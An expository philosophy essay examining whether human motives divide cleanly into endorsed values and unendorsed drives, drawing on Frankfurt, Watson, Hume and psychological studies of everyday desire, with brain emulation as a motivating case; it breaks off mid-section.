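# Whether a human mind has a well-defined boundary between endorsed values and unendorsed drives

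## What it would mean for the boundary to be well-defined

People do not endorse all of their desires. A smoker who has decided to quit may still want a cigarette after dinner and wish she didn't. Most of us would say that she values her health and merely has the craving. Philosophers who write about free will and self-government have tried to turn this everyday distinction into a theory, and psychiatrists use a version of it in diagnosis. It is much less clear whether every motive in a human mind is either an endorsed value or a drive the person merely has, or whether the distinction is clear only in a few familiar cases, such as addiction.

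In the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Plato argued that a thirsty man who refuses to drink must have two different things in his soul, because one part cannot pull both ways about the same thing at once. He divided the soul into reason, spirit (the seat of anger) and appetite. David Hume disagreed in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that reason alone never moves anybody, and that when people say reason has mastered passion, a calm passion has actually overcome a violent one. If Plato was right, the boundary might follow a division that already exists in the soul, but on Hume's view both sides are passions, so the boundary needs some other basis.

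### The main terms

A *motive* is anything in a person that inclines them to act, whether or not they approve of it. The definition is deliberately broad. Philosophers often use "desire" for any state that motivates, according to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, but some think that a judgement can move a person without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) includes the example of a parent who judges it good to go to a parent-teacher association meeting, where the judgement seems to be enough to motivate going. Under this definition, the parent has a motive whether or not they also desire to go.

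A *desire* in the more usual sense comes with several tendencies. Someone who wants tea will typically make some, enjoy the thought of it, keep returning to that thought, and feel that tea would be a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these tendencies is essential, and the most common answer is the tendency to act, but the choice makes little difference here.

A *drive* is a motive that arises and persists regardless of what the person judges good. Hunger, craving and anger are drives. Someone fasting for a medical test can be fully convinced that she should not eat and still be hungry. By contrast, Hume describes desiring a fruit because he believes it is delicious, and no longer desiring it once someone convinces him that he is mistaken.

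*Valuing* something, in the philosopher Gary Watson's sense, is judging it good or worth pursuing rather than merely wanting it. *Endorsement* is a person's standing behind one of their own motives. This definition has to be loose because theories disagree about what counts as standing behind a motive. Harry Frankfurt, for instance, looked for endorsement in second-order volitions. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or have something, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. *Identification* is taking a desire as one's own rather than experiencing it as alien.

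Wishing not to act on a motive is weaker evidence of disowning it than one might think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a person who wants to yell at a drunken reveler outside but also wants not to act on that desire, probably because the reveler might throw rocks at the window. This person may not object to their own anger and may only want to avoid a broken window. If they hold back because they want to be civil and tolerant, that comes closer to disowning the anger, though they may still think the anger was fair.

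The contrast between "endorsed values" and "unendorsed drives" also combines two distinctions: whether a motive persists against the person's judgement, and whether the person endorses it. Most parents' love for their children would survive any argument against it, which makes it a drive by the definition above, and most parents endorse it completely. Hume listed kindness to children alongside resentment among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures". So finding out that a motive is a drive does not settle whether the person endorses it, and the boundary that matters is between what a person endorses and what they do not.

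Psychiatrists call a motive or thought *ego-dystonic* when the person does not recognise it as their own or when it conflicts with their self-image (Denys, *Obsessionality & compulsivity*, 2011), and *ego-syntonic* when it fits that self-image. Denys gives the hypothetical example of a young mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder who is horrified by a recurring thought of strangling her baby daughter. *A consensus document on definition and diagnostic criteria for orthorexia nervosa* (2022) contrasts such obsessions with those in orthorexia, a fixation on healthy eating. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder try to suppress their obsessions, whereas people with orthorexia find theirs appropriate and desirable and do not want to ignore them. Agreement among the experts consulted was 93.1 percent on this point.

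A motive is "ego-dystonic" when it conflicts with a person's self-image, and a self-image can be wrong, as Denys stresses. A man who thinks of himself as modest may find his own hunger for praise foreign, which may show only that he has a flattering picture of himself. The young mother draws the opposite conclusion from her horror, fearing that having the thought "says something about who I really am". Feeling that a motive is alien is therefore some evidence that the person does not endorse it, but should not be the definition of "unendorsed".

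### Ruth, and a copy of Ruth

Ruth, an invented person, craves cigarettes, loves her son, and wants to be admired at work. She gets angry quickly when somebody slights her, and she feels guilty about missing church, although she no longer believes. Each test in the following sections has to classify each of these five motives as an endorsed value or an unendorsed drive.

Two of them look easy to place, with the craving outside the boundary and the love inside it. The other three are less obvious. The wish for admiration may be vanity, but it may also be part of why she does her job well. Her anger sometimes embarrasses her, but it also sometimes stops people from taking advantage of her. The guilt is the oddest of the five because, unlike Hume's longing for the fruit, it has outlasted the belief that once supported it.

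Ruth can leave all this unsorted in everyday life, but that becomes harder once somebody proposes to copy her. A *brain copy*, or upload, is a computer emulation of one person's whole brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, so that it "behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons". Some people hope that this would make it easier to align machines with human values, since nobody would have to write the values down. But the underlying reasons for what Ruth does include her craving for cigarettes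 and her temper, so a faithful copy would have them too. Making a copy that keeps only what she endorses would require a fact about whether she endorses each of her motives, including the awkward ones. A mistake could also last a long time. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that digital people could lock in values for an extended period because they would not die or physically age.

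### Three requirements

A well-defined boundary would have to meet three requirements. Every motive must be either endorsed or not (*determinacy*). All reasonable tests must classify it the same way (*agreement*). The classification must not change with time, mood or the wording of the question (*stability*).

A boundary can seem indeterminate only because nobody has looked hard enough for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index, and if she is still in doubt she can check a weight-for-height chart. He is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible inquiry could settle the matter. Ruth may not know whether she endorses her wish for admiration simply because she has never thought about it, and an evening of honest reflection might be enough to find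 out. Or there may be no answer for her to find. The same entry warns against concluding this too quickly. One can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable.

Still, some cases do not look like ignorance. *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) reviews a study in which 18 patients each wrote two letters to their illness, one addressing it as a friend and the other as an enemy, and found plenty to put in both. In another study in the review, of 14 people recruited through pro-anorexia websites, one participant described wanting to recover and not wanting to recover in the same sentence. It is hard to see what further question would have revealed which the participant really wanted. People can also be ambivalent in this way without being ill. Edwina Barvosa-Carter, whose work the Internet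 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* summarises, regards ambivalence as an inescapable part of much decision-making, especially for people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. If she is right, a theory that classes every motive as endorsed or unendorsed may describe people as more settled than they are.

Only reasonable tests have to agree, because anyone can make up a silly test that disagrees with all the others. At a minimum, a reasonable test gets the easy cases right and goes by the person's own attitudes, not an observer's morals. Tests that meet this standard can still disagree. Suppose a hypnotist has interfered with someone's desires about her own desires, a case critics have raised against Frankfurt. A test that considers only how her desires are arranged now would imply that she endorses whatever the hypnotist wanted her to endorse, while one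 that considers how she came by them, as John Christman's historical account does, would imply that she doesn't. Ruth hasn't been hypnotised, but somebody presumably taught her to feel guilty about missing church, and these two tests could well disagree about whether the guilt is hers.

Disagreement of this kind is a different fault from vagueness. A speaker who says "child" can explain whether she means somebody's offspring or somebody young, but she can't just declare the exact day on which a young person stops being a child. "Endorse" may also be ambiguous, with several meanings that are each precise enough, and a defender of the boundary could pick one. But that choice of definition would then decide whether Ruth's copy keeps her guilt, when one had hoped that a fact about Ruth would decide it.

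Stability is the hardest of the three to state because not every change counts against it. A person's concern for a child's welfare may move them more when they are cheerful than when they are low, and more when they are wide awake than when they are very sleepy. The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it seems wrong to conclude that they want the child's good less when they are sleepy. Mood and alertness affect how well the desire can influence action. So if Ruth is slow to get up for her son at three in the morning, that isn't evidence that her endorsement has lapsed.

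Some changes in endorsement are fairly harmless too. Ruth might think about her temper for ten years and come to regret it. The boundary would then have moved for a reason, and it could have been perfectly sharp at both dates, though anyone who edits a copy of her on a given day has only that day's answer to go by. Changes are damaging when her endorsement flips with something she would not count as a reason, such as a bad night or the phrasing of a question. Denys thinks ego-dystonia is bound to vary because the self-image behind it depends on circumstances. Other changes are difficult to classify. *A way of relating to life; myself and others* (2025), a study of how patients experience their eating disorders, found that the disorder became more ego-syntonic over time, to the point where patients could not talk about themselves or their emotions without filtering them through it. Calling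 the disorder "ego-syntonic" leaves open whether those patients came to endorse it or just lost the vantage point from which they could have rejected it.

A boundary can fall short of all this and still be useful. Noon is clearly day, even though twilight is neither clearly day nor clearly night and nobody can say exactly when it begins. Likewise, one motive of Ruth's that we could not classify would not show that there is no boundary. How much the blur matters depends on what decisions the boundary affects. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016) gives the example of the word "heap", which has no clear boundary and mostly does not need one, until the local council charges somebody with dumping a heap of sand in a public place and a large fine depends on whether it was one. Similarly, nobody has worked out criteria for sorting motives where no decision was needed, and nobody needs to decide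 how to classify Ruth's guilt until someone proposes to edit a copy of her.

Twilight is a short stretch between two long ones that people agree about, so it is a good model for a boundary that is indeterminate at the edges. It is a poor model for a boundary where the tests conflict or the answers drift. If two sound methods of telling day from night gave opposite answers at noon, or if the answer depended on the wording of the question, nobody would call that twilight. One hard case among Ruth's five motives would be tolerable, but it would be worse if the tests gave conflicting results about her love for her son.

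## Sorting motives by desires about desires

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that other animals have desires and some may even deliberate, but only humans seem to form desires about their own desires. He wanted to explain what makes someone a person and what makes a will free, not to sort a whole mind, but his account supplies a procedure for doing so. Ruth's first-order desire for a cigarette, for example, counts as endorsed if she wants it to be the one that moves her to act, and as unendorsed if she wants it not to move her.

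The question has to be about a second-order volition, because other second-order desires can give the wrong answer. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better. As Pomona College's course notes on the essay explain, this doctor wants to have the desire for the drug but doesn't want to take it. A test based only on whether he wants to have the craving would wrongly count it as endorsed.

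### Three addicts

Frankfurt's best-known examples are three drug addicts, who might all crave the drug equally.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He still wants the drug, and Rostbøll points out that he would not be an addict if he didn't. But he wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does, and his craving determines it instead. His craving is therefore unendorsed by this test, and Frankfurt thought such a person could meaningfully say that what moves him is "a force other than his own".

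The willing addict is delighted with his condition and wants the craving to move him, so the test classes it as endorsed. The craving would persist even if he came to hate it, so Frankfurt denied that the addict's will is free. Yet he also held that the addict takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", as Pomona College's notes quote him. The test can therefore class a desire as endorsed even when the person could not resist it.

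The wanton addict has never considered the matter. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's word for a creature with first-order desires and no second-order volitions, and he applied it to all non-human animals, young children and some adults. A wanton may be clever and have conflicting desires, but it does not care which of them it acts on, so the test cannot sort this addict's desires into endorsed and unendorsed.

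That third outcome is a problem for determinacy, because people who are not wantons in general may still have no second-order volition about a particular motive. Ruth has presumably never formed a view on whether her desire for a window seat on the bus ought to move her. If someone asked her, she might form one only in response.

The philosopher Nathan Stout raised a related worry in *Autism, Metacognition, and the Deep Self* (2017). Some research suggests that many autistic people find metacognition, or thinking about one's own mental states, harder than others do. If having a real self, or being responsible for one's actions, requires attitudes towards one's own desires, then some autistic people would count as less responsible than they plainly are. Stout took this as a reason to doubt such theories. It is also a reason to doubt them as ways of sorting motives, since someone who rarely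 thinks about her desires can still care a great deal about her friends or her work.

### Preferences among preferences

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, proposed a notation for these structures in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974). Let S stand for "John smokes" and ¬S for "John does not smoke", and write "pref" for "is preferred to". John, who smokes and wishes he didn't want to, then has two preferences:

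- First order: S pref ¬S
- Second order: (¬S pref S) pref (S pref ¬S)

In words, John prefers smoking to not smoking, but he would rather have the opposite preference. The notation allows any number of levels. The psychologist Keith Stanovich carries the example one level further in a passage from his book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, which the blog post *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces. John can compare his second-order preference with his first-order one, and the comparison can go either way:

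- Ratifying: [(¬S pref S) pref (S pref ¬S)] pref [S pref ¬S]
- Undermining: [S pref ¬S] pref [(¬S pref S) pref (S pref ¬S)]

If the third level ratifies the second, John is under more pressure to do something about his smoking, such as joining a programme or staying out of smoky bars. If it undermines the second, he still wishes he did not want to smoke, but he cares about this less than about smoking. Stanovich suspects that John will then do little about the habit and may eventually lose the wish. Outside social matters, Stanovich thinks three levels is a realistic limit for most people.

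"Prefer" usually means "prefer overall", which makes John's second-order preference look odd. If he prefers smoking overall, why would he want a preference that would lead him to give it up? The natural reply is that he cares about which preferences he has as well as what they get him. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) models this formally, with an evaluator who values a choice both for its outcome and for what it reveals about the chooser's preferences. The paper opens with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. When her husband asks why she didn't just tell him to do them, she replies that he should want to. Her preference is about his desires, and Ruth's parents may well have had the same kind of preference about her churchgoing.

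### Why the second level should have authority

In the undermining case, John's first and third levels favour smoking and his second level opposes it. The notation displays the conflict without telling us which level speaks for John. Frankfurt's critics thought that his test had the same gap even with only two levels. Their objection runs as follows:

1. Ruth's desire not to be moved by her craving is itself a desire.
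2. The craving does not speak for Ruth merely because she has it, so the second-order desire cannot speak for her merely because she has it either.
3. If it speaks for her because a third-order desire supports it, then the third-order desire needs support too, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of endorsements, so the series has to stop somewhere.
5. If it stops at some level for no reason, the choice of level is arbitrary. If there is a reason, then that reason gives the desire its authority, and being second-order does not.

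In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson gave the best-known version of this objection, writing that to bring second-order desires into a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". He also asked whether one can be a wanton about one's own second-order desires. For example, a man might want his ambition to move him, because his friends are ambitious, and also want his love of a quiet life to move him. He has second-order volitions, so he is not a wanton by Frankfurt's definition, but he may not care which of them wins, just as Frankfurt's wanton addict doesn't care whether his desire to take the drug or his desire to abstain wins.

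Watson also doubted that people normally begin by inspecting their desires. He thought they first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that any wish about which desire should move them follows from the answer. His own theory therefore starts from judgements about what is good.

Stanovich proposes giving up the idea that any level of desire has special authority. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a boat at sea, who must stand on some planks while they replace others and risk standing on a rotten one. This may well describe how people revise their desires, but it doesn't help sort them, because when a person's levels disagree, none of them settles what she endorses.

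### Frankfurt's three replies

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in his 1971 essay. He answered that when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question about them remains. Watson found this unhelpful because if "decisive" only means that the person refuses to go any higher, she has stopped arbitrarily. If a decisive commitment has some special authority, then the commitment is what matters, and people can commit themselves directly to actions. Ruth could commit herself to not smoking without forming any view about her craving.

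Frankfurt tried again in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987). According to Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, he admitted that his earlier wording had been "terribly obscure". He compared evaluating desires to checking arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures can always check the total again, but stopping is not arbitrary once the results agree and there is no reason to expect another calculation to disagree. Likewise, a person can stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict and expects none. Frankfurt called a commitment without reservations *wholehearted*.

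The comparison shows that stopping can be reasonable. But a column of figures has a correct total whether or not anybody adds it up, so agreement between the checks is evidence that the total is right. Frankfurt thought that a decision *makes* a desire fully the person's own, so there is no such fact to discover before the decision. The person can be wrong about whether any conflict remains, but apparently about nothing else. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt’s concept of identification*, describes an agent who decides on something without reservation and, when asked why, says that he just feels like it. Frankfurt has to accept this case because he said that people may form second-order volitions in a "capricious and irresponsible" way. Chen's example seems more damaging to an account of freedom than to a test of endorsement, since people surely endorse some things on a whim. Still, anyone who edited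 a copy of that man would be relying on his whim to decide which of his motives to keep.

A second difficulty is whether the desires a person decides against still belong to him. Frankfurt described a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on an achievement but also notices a spiteful desire to injure the acquaintance. Frankfurt held that if the man sides decisively with the first desire, the spite becomes external to him even though he still feels it. Peeters asks whose desire it is in that case. David Velleman, whom Peeters discusses, suspected that people who disown motives in this way are confusing themselves with their ideal of themselves. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, makes a similar point with Thomas Nagel's example of someone who is greedy or envious but behaves perfectly through sheer effort of will. Scanlon thinks the envy still belongs to this person and should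 affect what we think of him, even though he rejects it.

Frankfurt can keep his test if he gives up the claim that unendorsed desires are external to the person. The spiteful man does not endorse his spite, but it is still his. If so, deleting an unendorsed motive from the brain copy would remove part of the person.

Frankfurt gave the third reply in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), where he said that the series ends when the person is *satisfied*. He defined satisfaction as a state of the whole psychic system that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". The person needn't approve of anything or decide anything. This stops the regress, because an absence is not another attitude that would itself need endorsement.

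This kind of satisfaction can have bad causes. Suppose a man fights his drinking for years, becomes depressed, and loses interest in fighting it. He now has no inclination to change anything, so by the 1992 definition he is satisfied, and he would seem to identify with his remaining desire to drink. Peeters cites Velleman for this objection and adds that boredom, laziness or resignation could produce the same result.

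Frankfurt said that the absence must not be "wantonly unselfconscious", which seems to mean that the person has to have considered his own state and found no urge to change it. That would rule out somebody who never thinks about himself, but not the depressed drinker, who may think about himself all day. As Peeters notes, the requirement also brings back the kind of attitude that Frankfurt was trying to do without. A wanton can be satisfied if satisfaction doesn't include reflection, but including it raises the question of what gives the reflection its authority.

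Manipulation is an even harder problem for this version. The earlier hypnotist, who interfered with someone's desires about her desires, might have left her with a vague discomfort that the test could detect. A more skilful hypnotist would remove that discomfort too. She would then be perfectly satisfied and so meet the definition, which sets no condition on how satisfaction comes about. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* partly defends Frankfurt, arguing that critics who complain about missing ethical foundations often overlook his real aim of avoiding passivity in what one cares about. But the drinker and the hypnotised woman both meet his definition even though they are passive.

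### Ambivalence

Frankfurt distinguished two kinds of ambivalence, which Chen calls integrated and separated. Someone who wants to see a film and play football can do one today and the other tomorrow, so both desires can be fully hers. In separated ambivalence, the desires oppose each other, so scheduling can't satisfy both. The standard example is a patient of Freud's known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Frankfurt regarded such a divided will as a kind of illness. The divided person doesn't know what he really wants, and he can't pursue his goals effectively because part of him always works against them. The cure, in Frankfurt's view, is to side wholeheartedly with one desire and disown the other.

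Velleman read the same case the other way. He argued, as Peeters reports, that the Rat Man became ill because he acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred, so the two feelings never mixed and he remained divided. On this reading, something like the remedy Frankfurt recommends caused the illness. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, whereas a person who disowns a desire can remain fully aware of it. This is a fair reply to the charge that identification is just repression, but it doesn't show that siding with one feeling is healthier than living with both. A woman who nurses a demanding father may love him and resent him, with good reasons for each, and pressing her to disown the resentment seems more likely to make her dishonest than to resolve her inner conflict.

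Chen also thinks that wholeheartedness is too strict a requirement, and gives the example of two dieters, Jones and Joe, who both judge it better not to drink cola but want some anyway. Jones usually acts on his judgement, while Joe is weak-willed. It would be strange to say that Jones's restraint is not his own just because he has some reservations about it. Chen therefore distinguishes *weak identification*, which requires an endorsing second-order volition, from *strong identification*, which also requires that there be no conflict.

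Either view makes the boundary less determinate. If endorsement requires wholeheartedness, the woman endorses neither her love nor her resentment until she makes up her mind, and there may be nothing to discover before then. If weak identification is enough, she may endorse both, and the test doesn't settle which of them should guide her. Chen adds that identification comes in degrees, which seems true to life. But somebody would have to choose a cut-off before we could use how strongly she endorses a motive to decide whether she endorses it. Even Watson, who accepted that a person can have irresolvable tensions, suspected that someone with a severe enough split has no standpoint at all.

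### How often people's desires conflict

If most everyday desires were contested in this way, the boundary would be hard to draw almost everywhere. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, collected some of the best data on how often this happens. They gave pocket devices to 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, for a week. Seven times a day, at random moments, the devices prompted participants to report any desire they had felt in the last half hour, how strong it was, how far it conflicted with their personal goals, and whether they had tried to resist it.

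The participants reported 7,827 desires. They rated 53.2 percent as not conflicting with any goal and the rest as mildly (14.7 percent), somewhat (12.4 percent), quite (10.9 percent) or highly (8.8 percent) conflicting. They tried to resist 42 percent of the desires. They acted on about 17 percent of those they tried to resist and about 70 percent of those they did not. Their mean age was 25 and nearly three quarters were students, so the proportions may differ for other people.

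The strength of a desire was unrelated to whether it caused conflict (the correlation was 0.0003), so strength doesn't indicate which desires people would disown. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, broke the same data down by kind of desire. Desires for sleep and for non-alcoholic drinks were about equally strong (4.54 and 4.27 on a scale from 0 to 7), but average conflict was 1.69 for sleep and 0.37 for drinks on a scale from 0 to 4. Desires for tobacco and alcohol had the lowest average strength of any kind, though one might expect these two substances to produce overwhelming cravings.

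Sleep also shows why goal conflict differs from Frankfurt's test. A student who wants a nap during a lecture may resist it for now without disowning her desire for sleep. The share of desires that people disown is therefore probably far below the 47 percent that involved some conflict. The measure can also miss cases, because a person can fail to notice a conflict or fail to mind it. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, participants who felt especially entitled reported less conflict, although outside raters judged the kinds of desires they had to be slightly more problematic (a result just short of statistical significance).

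Further work suggests that people struggle more often to get themselves to act than to resist temptation. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* draws on 41,461 reports, of which 33.9 percent involved a self-control conflict. About a fifth of those conflicts were about resisting something tempting, and the rest were about starting an activity or continuing it, with studying the most common example of both. When a student can't make herself open a book, the problem is mostly that her desire to study is too weak. Frankfurt's procedure begins with a desire the person has, so it captures her problem only indirectly, as an unwelcome desire to stay on the sofa.

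Other psychologists have measured something closer to second-order desires. In *Wanting other attitudes*, DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) compared people's attitudes with the attitudes they wanted to have. Someone might like Scotch, for instance, but wish she liked it less. The wider the gap, the more ambivalent people felt. In the fifth study, people with wider gaps acted less consistently with their attitudes, and in the sixth, they wanted more strongly to reduce the conflict. The feeling of ambivalence mediated both effects, which held when the researchers controlled for how mixed people's evaluations actually were. Wanting a different attitude therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of having mixed evaluations.

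In *Desired Attitudes Guide Actual Attitude Change*, Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues found in five more recent datasets that desired attitudes also predict how actual attitudes change. But DeMarree's laboratory at the University at Buffalo, summarising the field in *Motivated Attitude Change*, says that attempts to change only sometimes succeed and that the gaps between desired and actual attitudes often persist.

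This is decent evidence that second-order desires are real and have effects. Watson never denied that they exist, but he asked why they should represent the person's own view, and this evidence does not answer him. If anything, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' work makes his question more pressing, because it explores how political and moral factors motivate people to want attitudes they do not have. Somebody may wish she liked her party's candidate more because she believes in the party, or because she is afraid of what her friends would think. In the second case, her second-order desire comes from a motive she might well disown.

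### Ruth's five motives

Frankfurt designed the test for cases like Ruth's craving for cigarettes. She wants a cigarette, wants that desire not to move her, and has no conflicting second-order desire, so the craving counts as unendorsed. But if she gave up trying to quit and stopped minding the craving, it would count as endorsed under the 1992 version.

Ruth's love for her son counts as endorsed, although this result is somewhat hard to get from the 1971 version, because she has probably never formed a desire to be moved by her love. She just looks after him. The satisfaction account fits her case better, since she has no inclination to change how she feels about him and the account requires no further attitude.

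Whether Ruth endorses her wish for admiration depends on what it makes her do. She is happy for it to help her finish a difficult report, but would rather it didn't make her fish for compliments at lunch. One could split the motive in two and sort each half separately, but there may be only one wish with two kinds of effect.

Ruth's anger is similar. She wants it to move her when a colleague takes credit for her work, but not when a waiter is slow. As with the film and the football match, each response has its proper occasion. But Ruth cannot choose when she is quick to anger, and a copy of her would have the same temper on both occasions. She may be ambivalent about having this temper. Frankfurt considered this kind of ambivalence a defect, while his critics consider it reasonable.

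The test gives its least stable result for Ruth's guilt about missing church. Ruth no longer believes, so she may well want the guilt not to move her, which would make it unendorsed under the 1971 version. But the people who taught her to feel guilty probably also taught her that a decent person ought to feel guilty, and she may still partly want to be that kind of person. She would then have two conflicting second-order desires, and the test gives no reason to prefer the one that agrees with her present beliefs. Or she may have stopped struggling with the guilt years ago and have no inclination to get rid of it, in which case the 1992 version would count it as hers.

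## Sorting motives by whether their object is judged good

Watson's own theory relies on a person's judgements about what is good. In "Free Agency", Watson pointed out that "what she most wants" can mean either the object of her strongest desire or what she values most. On a bad evening, Ruth most wants a cigarette in the first sense and to stay off cigarettes in the second.

Watson used elementary decision theory to explain the difference between Hume's and Plato's views of reason. A person choosing between actions can assign each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, weight these numbers by how likely each action is to produce each outcome, and choose the action with the highest expected score. In Hume's view, reason estimates the probabilities and does the arithmetic but does not set the desirability numbers, while in Plato's view it sets those too. Watson agreed with Plato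 that judging something good is itself a source of motivation, independent of appetite.

A person therefore has two systems. Her *valuational system* consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, yield her judgements about what to do all things considered. Her *motivational system* consists of the considerations that actually move her. The two must overlap a good deal, because if someone says she values charity but never feels any inclination to give, we have reason to doubt that she values it. But they need not coincide. A kleptomaniac's thefts seem unfree because his desire to steal operates regardless of what he thinks worth doing. Watson thought the two systems would coincide completely in God, as traditionally conceived, and that animals have no valuational system.

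Watson was explaining unfree action, but his distinction also suggests a way to sort motives into endorsed and unendorsed, by whether the person judges their objects good.

### Why the source of a want matters

To tell whether one of Ruth's wants reflects her values, we need to know why she has it, so a list of what she wants is not enough. Watson argued that the distinction between valuing and desiring does not depend on what a person wants, because the same want can have several sources. Someone may want lunch because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, because eating is pleasant, or for all three reasons at once.

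People sometimes want things they don't value at all. Watson's examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. According to Watson, the player doesn't see some good in hitting his opponent that is outweighed by the costs; he sees no good in it at all. In the terms of decision theory, he doesn't assign the injury even a small positive value.

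Those urges pass in moments, but Watson thought a person could be estranged from a lasting desire in the same way. He imagined a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and compared him with a celibate who has decided that abstinence will give him the most fulfilling life. The celibate gives up something he considers worth having for something better, while the other man thinks he loses nothing by going without sex. His unsatisfied desire is uncomfortable, which gives him some reason to relieve it, but a cold shower would do that as well as sex would. Watson admitted that estrangement this complete is probably rare. Even this man might have to concede that indulgence would be pleasant and that pleasure counts for something.

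We can't sort motives by how moral they sound, because feelings of conscience can be as alien to a person as appetites. Watson described someone who grew up thinking that one should never divorce, now sees no justification for keeping the marriage going, and still recoils from ending it. The person may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about going against the aversion. But the aversion rests only on upbringing and persists without support from current judgement, so Watson considered it nonrational in the same sense as hunger.

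### Wanting something more than one values it

In the more common and less clear-cut kind of divergence, a person values what she wants but wants it more strongly than she values it. She might think another hour in bed is worth something and a morning's work is worth more, yet still want the hour in bed more. Most of the conflicts Hofmann and colleagues recorded in Würzburg, over things like sleep, were presumably of this kind.

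The test can't give a yes or no for every motive, because not every mismatch is like the squash player's. The sleeper judges the object of her desire good but doesn't endorse the desire's strength, and a desire can be too strong by a little or by a lot.

Counting the excess as unendorsed and the rest as endorsed would require a common scale for how strongly she wants something and how highly she rates it. It is hard to see what that scale could be, since wanting concerns what moves her and rating concerns how she ranks things. We can at least detect a reversal, where she wants bed more than work but ranks work above bed. But a reversal depends on the alternatives, and the same desire for bed would fit her ranking on a Sunday with nothing to do.

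### Values that depend on appetites

Watson thought that reason and appetite need not conflict. We value dinner partly for its nourishment but also because we enjoy it, and we would not enjoy it if we never got hungry. In this case, as with sex, part of what a person values is being moved by appetite, and she judges that she would lose something worthwhile if the appetite went away. This explains a eunuch's sorrow, and why people feel uneasy when they imagine a life in which somebody keeps eliminating their hunger and feeds them tasteless capsules.

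A person who had never had the appetite could not fully understand the value others place on satisfying it. Watson's other example is tobacco. Someone who has never craved it would find it incomprehensible to finish a good meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. He adds in a footnote that H. G. Wells reportedly considered the attainment of a world society and sex the two most important themes of his life.

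These examples rule out a stricter test, on which a person endorses only the motives that originate in her judgements of value. By that standard nobody would endorse their own hunger, even if they thought eating was one of the best things in life. A better test is whether she judges the motive's object good, wherever the motive came from. But then the things on either side of the boundary are no longer independent. She values dinner only because of a drive, so removing the hunger from a copy of her would probably remove that value too.

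### How settled a person's judgements are

Watson identified a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He conceded that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a plan this articulate, but he thought everyone has some more or less long-term aims and some principles they are willing to defend. He also allowed that a person's standpoint need not be completely determinate, that she may not know what to say about some things, and that a passing desire can temporarily affect her judgement of its object. Ruth may never have judged the objects of many of her motives either way.

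In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper objects that calling certain ends "defensible" does not make them so. Suppose somebody's favourite activity is howling at the moon. Unless Watson explains what makes a life good or defensible, howling could define such a life for this person, and we can still ask what gives it authority. Piper concludes that without such an explanation, Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values.

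This objection matters less for sorting motives than for showing that someone's values are rational. If the howler sincerely judges howling good, she endorses it. The same applies to a case that Oxford University Press (2015) adapts from the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo, the son of a cruel dictator on an isolated island, meets no values except his father's, adopts them, and beats peasants on a whim when he comes to power. He thinks he is doing right, so his cruelty counts as endorsed under Watson's test, and that seems correct. Uncomfortably, JoJo acquired his judgement in much the same way as the person in the other example acquired an aversion to divorce. The difference is that JoJo still agrees with what he learned.

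Watson argued that a person's judgements represent her point of view in a way that second-order desires do not, because she can repudiate any one of her values only by relying on others. If she repudiated all of them at once, she would have no point of view left from which to do it. This is a good argument for the authority of the valuational system as a whole, but a much weaker one for any single judgement within it, since she might reject that judgement in light of the rest.

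### Standing behind what one does not judge best

In *Free Action and Free Will*, Watson (1987) conceded that endorsement and judgement are less closely linked than he had supposed, because people sometimes fully endorse doing what they do not judge best. A student may go out dancing the night before an exam because she loves dancing, even though she knows she would do better to stay in. Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, she does not feel estranged from what she is doing.

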